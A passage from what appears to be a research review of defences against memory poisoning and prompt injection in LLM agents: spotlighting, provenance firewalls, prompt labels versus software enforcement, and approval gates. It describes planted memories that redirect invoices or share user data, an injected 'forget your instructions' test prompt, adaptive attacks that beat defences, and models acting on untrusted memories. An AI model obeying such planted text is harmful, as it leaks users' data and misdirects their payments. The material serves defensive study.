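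How easily people can find and read a memory depends on its format. In one *MemSecBench* case, an attacker planted a rule telling the agent to share smart-home data with an after-sales team without asking again. OpenClaw's own memory stored it as "Rule 6" in a text file, which anyone could open and read. Mem0 stored it as a database row containing the text, timestamps and a list of 1,536 numbers used for searching. The agent cited the row's identifier when it applied the rule, so an investigator could have found the entry. An ordinary user would have needed a tool to read it.

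The advantage is greatest when each memory is a separate entry. ChatGPT's improved memory instead keeps updating a broad summary, and OpenAI says the version users can read may omit details. If a user deletes a line from the summary but keeps the chat it came from, a later update could presumably restore the line. This may be one reason OpenAI tells users to delete the source as well.

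## Are labels in the prompt enough, or must software enforce them?

A developer who has recorded where each memory came from can show that source to the model as a label and leave the decision to the model. With runtime enforcement, ordinary software instead checks the source and allows or blocks the proposed action. In a test of both on the same tasks, labels alone stopped nearly all planted memories on four of six current models. Enforcement stopped them on all six, except where a simulated user approved a bad value. It required about one exchange with the user for each outside fact the agent had to act on.

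### Marking text for the model

Marking untrusted text was an early defence against prompt injection. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tried three forms of it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts symbols such as << and >> around a document. Datamarking replaces the spaces with a special character, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner". Encoding converts the whole document to a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads. In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

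They tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to forget the model's instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack worked 50–60% of the time. A plain warning in the system prompt hardly helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

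Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them. They suggested using a new random marker for every request. The chance of guessing a marker of k characters from a set of N is 1/Nᵏ, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. They compared the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so people could make free calls by imitating the tones. Spotlighting separates instructions from data better, but both still reach the model in the same prompt.

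Attackers don't need the marker to beat spotlighting. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that a search program adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A related defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, did equally badly. One attack beat it by presenting the malicious steps as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task.

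It is also unclear whether spotlighting works by telling the model where text came from. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) inserted a special token after every eight characters of the emails Gemini read. They found that this helped mainly by disrupting how a planted command splits into tokens.

Spotlighting also does little against a plain claim such as the Acme line, because it is a defence against commands. To guard against such claims, a label has to limit what the model does with them.

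### Deciding outside the model

Software can look up the source of the claim that Reyes handles Acme's billing, though it can't judge whether the claim is true. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, specify a gate outside the model that makes this kind of source check for every action. Approvals reach the gate only through a channel that the model can't write to, so nothing the model generates can count as an approval. They prove that the design is sound under stated assumptions but report no measurements.

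Such a gate depends on software recording the source when it saves the memory. *SMSR* (2026) proves that no fixed filter that reads only a memory's text can guarantee protection when the memory is retrieved, because an attacker with unlimited resources can always write an entry that passes the filter and matches the search. The proof concerns the worst case, so a filter might still do well in practice, but it may not catch plain false statements. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), Karunanidhi reports that content screening caught none of 360 false memories that contained nothing suspicious.

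### A firewall for memories

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, describes a working gate called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. It acts when the agent saves a memory and again when the agent proposes an action.

When the agent saves a memory, the model writes only the text. The platform adds the source, the change history and one of six trust levels. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If an attacker gets the words "the user confirmed this" into the text, the trust level stays the same.

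When the agent proposes an action, the firewall finds the memories that support it. If the agent cites a memory by its identifier, the firewall uses that one. Otherwise, it compares details of the action, such as the recipient or account, with the details on record for each memory. If several memories match, it keeps them all. A claim q in a memory m then gets no more authority than its least trusted support:

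auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o supports q }

o stands for anything the agent observed that supports the claim, such as an email or a message from the user. Only a recorded confirmation can raise the claim's authority, and it counts only for the same user, target and kind of action.

The firewall then compares this authority with the level that the action's risk requires:

| Action | Authority required |
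|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| Sending, posting or deleting | User-confirmed |
| Buying, booking or paying | User-confirmed |
| Changing a password | User-confirmed |

The email about Acme is rated "external", so the agent may use it to look something up. Sending the invoice requires a confirmed recipient, so the firewall blocks the email to Reyes until the user confirms her. The firewall rates each claim separately, so the user's confirmation of Acme's payment terms doesn't also confirm Reyes, even if the model stored both in the same sentence.

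Under this rule, extra evidence can't raise a claim's authority. Two independent emails that name Reyes are better evidence than one, but the claim stays at "external", and adding support from a source of unknown origin would lower its authority. The benefit is that an attacker gains nothing by repeating a claim, a tactic that worked well against the models Schuster and colleagues tested.

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the firewall to see which ones mattered. The table covers 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, with memories written by two small models.

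| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3 8B (%) | Legitimate actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 100 | – |
| Filter for dangerous text | 26.7 | 30.0 | 50 |
| Source in the memory's text, no gate | 96.7 | 100 | – |
| Gate, but no source on record | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Full firewall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Describing a memory's source in its text did nothing to stop these attacks. In another test, where a model had to infer the source from the wording, a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive version let through 98.4% of attacks.

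The full firewall also stopped all 629 attacks in a larger set based on records of agent runs. These results follow almost directly from the design of the tests, in which every attack relied on unconfirmed outside text and every legitimate high-risk action came with a confirmation. The tests show that the software applies its rule correctly, but they don't measure how often it would have to interrupt a real user.

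The firewall can also block a confirmed action if the search misses the memory that holds the confirmation. When each case had 20 distracting memories and the search returned only ten results, this happened to 20.6% of legitimate actions. With 20 results, the rate was 1.0%.

### Labels and enforcement on the same tasks

Motwani, an independent researcher, compared prompt labels with software enforcement in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, using six models from 2025 and 2026. Each run simulates 60 sessions of an office assistant dealing with 20 invented companies. The user states 20 details, such as a payout account or a billing contact. Another 15 correct details arrive only in outside documents, such as suppliers' emails.

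Each run also has 30 planted items, ten each of three kinds. One kind is a standing order to copy material to an outside address. Another contradicts a value the user gave, and the third fills in a detail the user never mentioned. The assistant receives 135 requests, some to act, such as paying an invoice, and others only to prepare a draft. Each model did five runs, for a total of 150 planted items.

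The model proposed what to remember and which memory to use, and software did the rest under one of three conditions:

- **No defence.** Memories have no source.
- **Labels.** The software marks the user's statements as trusted. It marks anything the model notes after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted and adds the document's identifier. The model sees these labels but can ignore them.
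- **Enforcement.** The labels stay, and the software adds rules. An untrusted memory can't start an action, and a value from the user outranks any other. If the agent wants to act on an untrusted value, the software shows the user the value with its source and asks for approval.

The simulated user approved every correct value and one in ten of the planted ones. The table shows how often planted items succeeded. The last column shows how often each model used an untrusted memory when it could see the labels, had to act, and had no trusted memory.

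| Model | Saved to memory (%) | No defence (%) | Labels (%) | Enforcement (%) | Used untrusted memory to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 | 347 of 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 275 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 19 of 196 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 | 145 of 214 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 197 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 94 |

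Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 2% and 93% of the time, mostly because the models differed in what they saved. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five saved something from only 34 of 290 documents with blunt wording such as "Always use", but some of them saved plainly worded items much more often. GPT-6 Luna saved 37 of 50. Caution about saving also excluded legitimate information, since Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payout accounts that arrived in outside documents.

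Even Llama could tell trusted memories from untrusted ones by their labels. In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it used the trusted one. But when there was no trusted memory, Llama used the untrusted one despite its label almost every time, and GPT-6.1 Terra did so about two-thirds of the time.

With enforcement, the only successes were on Llama, all of them through approvals by the simulated user. Motwani also varied how careless that user was:

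| Planted values the user approves (%) | Success on Llama 4 Maverick (%) | Success on GPT-6.1 Terra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 15.3 | 4.0 |

Success on Llama stayed well below the approval rate, probably because the rules block two of the three kinds of planted item before the user sees them. Only items that fill a gap should produce an approval request. These are a third of the total, so a user who approves half of them would let through about 16.7% of all planted items, close to the 15.3% in the table. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, success stayed at zero even with the most careless user, because these models never proposed to act on an untrusted value.

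Motwani used fixed templates for the planted texts, one prompt wording, and an invented workload, so the experiment is better evidence about the difference between labels and enforcement than about which model is safest.

### What enforcement costs

To measure the cost, Motwani removed the planted items, which left 105 requests per run with a known right answer. The 15 correct details from outside documents each cost one exchange with the user, the first time the agent had to act on them:

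15 / 105 ≈ 14%

The agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, whichever model they used. After each exchange with the user, the software stored the value as the user's own statement and didn't ask for it again. How often it asks therefore depends on the number of outside facts, not the number of requests. If the same 15 facts had served 1,000 requests, the software would have involved the user in 1.5% of them.

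The table shows what happened to the requests. The last three columns break down the 14% that the agents didn't complete alone under enforcement.

| Model | Completed alone, no defence (%) | Completed alone, labels (%) | Completed alone, enforcement (%) | Completed after approval (%) | Model asked the user (%) | Detail missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
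| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

When the value was labeled untrusted, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash prompted the user for the detail. Llama tried to use the value, so the software prompted the user to approve it. Approving a value takes less effort than answering an open question, since the value is already on the screen, but that probably also makes it easier to approve a wrong value.

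The real burden could be higher, because the simulated user always knew the right answer and the facts never changed. It could also be lower, because the software labelled everything the model noted in a session according to the documents it had read in that session, and so wrongly labelled some facts untrusted.

### Merging, expiry and retraction

The cautious models completed fewer requests on their own with labels only than when software also enforced the labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, completed 75% on its own with labels only and 86% with enforcement. The difference came from how the software merged memories.

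Every five sessions, the software combined entries on the same topic and kept the newest value. In the label condition, the merged entry took the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date of its parts. When a user's recent confirmation of a supplier's account was merged with an old email about that account, the confirmed answer was therefore labeled untrusted, and a cautious model asked the user for it again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user in this condition, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. Under enforcement, the software kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, and the repeated questions stopped.

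The blanket label in AuthMem-Bench was a more extreme version of the same mistake, because it marked every memory as unendorsed. Taking the lowest trust level is safe only if the software applies it to each claim separately and does not override the user's confirmation, as in the firewall.

Untrusted entries also expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory before it takes effect, but it also deletes correct facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini and Llama were never missing a detail without a defence, but under enforcement they were missing one in 1–4% of requests. Values the user had approved no longer expired, so approvals also preserved useful facts.

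At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that carried a planted item, along with whatever the agent had derived from it. Without labels, 67–93% of the saved items stayed in memory, depending on the model, because the agent's notes didn't record their source. With labels, none stayed, but a correct fact that the model had noted in the same session would disappear too.

### Hiding untrusted memories from the agent

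*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memories from the main agent so that it can't act on them without approval. A separate model without tools reads the memories, and the main agent sees only a placeholder for each value. Before the agent can use a value, a gate displays it in full with its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model decides whether to approve it. Jiang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that, under this design, every detail passed to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the gate approved in exactly that form for that tool. The proof assumes that the approvals themselves are correct.

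They tested the design on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory until a later session. Even when the gate approved everything, attacks succeeded only 0–10% of the time across four models, compared with up to 80% for memory systems without a defence. No attack succeeded when the gate always decided correctly or when a language model ran it. However, small models running the gate also rejected useful values. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, the usefulness score was 90 out of 100 with a perfect gate and 50 when Qwen 3.5 4B ran the gate.

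An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not a purpose. If the user approves Dana Reyes's address for the June invoice, the agent can later email other documents to that address without asking again.

PerMIT also lets users share approvals, so a memory many people have approved needs no further check. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut the number of approvals each person had to give by 38%.

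### Why labels work in some tests and fail in others

Labels nearly eliminated the problem on four of the models Motwani tested and worked well for most models in AuthMem-Bench. But Kwon's "unverified" tag was unreliable, and marking a record as unchecked made no difference in Bronder's test. No experiment has varied all the conditions that might explain these different results, so the explanation here is an inference from comparing the experiments.

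The labels that Zhan and colleagues used in AuthMem-Bench came with a rule about what the model may do, whereas the tag that Kwon used in a budget task stated only that nobody had reconciled the figure. A model can treat that figure as the best one it has without contradicting the tag.

Some models seem to apply their own rule about when to use untrusted memories. With Motwani's labels, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never acted on an untrusted memory when it had no trusted one, but it used such memories in 74 of 156 drafts, where a mistake does little harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash used them for neither actions nor drafts, which made it safe but less helpful.

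A label also helps more when the model has a better option. All six of Motwani's models used the trusted memory when they could see one, and Kwon's agents decided correctly once they had a directory to check. If there is no better source, the model needs to be able to ask the user. The lack of a better option can't fully explain why labels fail, because Claude Opus 5 could have abstained in Bronder's test but usually repeated the unchecked code.

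The effect of labels also depends on the model. Llama 4 Maverick had the same labels and option to ask as Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it almost never asked. GPT-5.4 mini was a similar exception in AuthMem-Bench. Motwani suggests that most of the hosted models may have respected labels because vendors trained them to distrust tool results, but did not test this.

A developer can test whether a model follows labels in the prompt, but the next update may behave differently. Software enforcement removes that uncertainty. It also works well with a cautious model, because the rules reduce repeated questions and the model avoids making most of the dangerous approval requests.

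### Ways around enforcement

Good results against fixed attacks are weak evidence that a defence will stop attacks designed to get around it. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with such adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most. Motwani's attacks didn't adapt, so labels would probably do worse against an attacker who does.

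Rewording a planted memory doesn't change its source, so rewording can't directly defeat software enforcement. An attacker would have to get an approval, corrupt a label, or cause harm through actions that the rules treat as low-risk. Xu and colleagues say their tests don't fully cover attacks in which a series of low-risk actions adds up to a harmful one.

Approvals are an obvious target for attackers. Motwani cites field studies in which people sometimes clicked through security warnings at high rates. A mistaken approval also lasts, because Motwani's software then stores the planted value as the user's own statement, which doesn't expire. Even a careful user can approve a false value if they check it in the wrong place. The owner of the invoicing firm, when asked whether Dana Reyes is Acme's billing contact, might search their inbox, find the forged email from J. Ortiz and approve. Jiang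 and colleagues leave open how well a model would work as a gatekeeper against attackers who search for text that fools it.

A label can also be wrong. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes a provenance claim as "part of the content, not a proof of the content." The firewall partly avoids this problem by ignoring claims in the text and reading the platform's records, but those records can be incomplete or corrupt. When Xu and colleagues deleted the source from 20% of records, no attacks succeeded, but the firewall blocked 18.6% of legitimate actions. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when they forged 10% of the confirmations, and 11.2% of the time when they marked 10% of risky actions as read-only.

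Even accurate records wouldn't stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because the company's text arrives as the user's own message.
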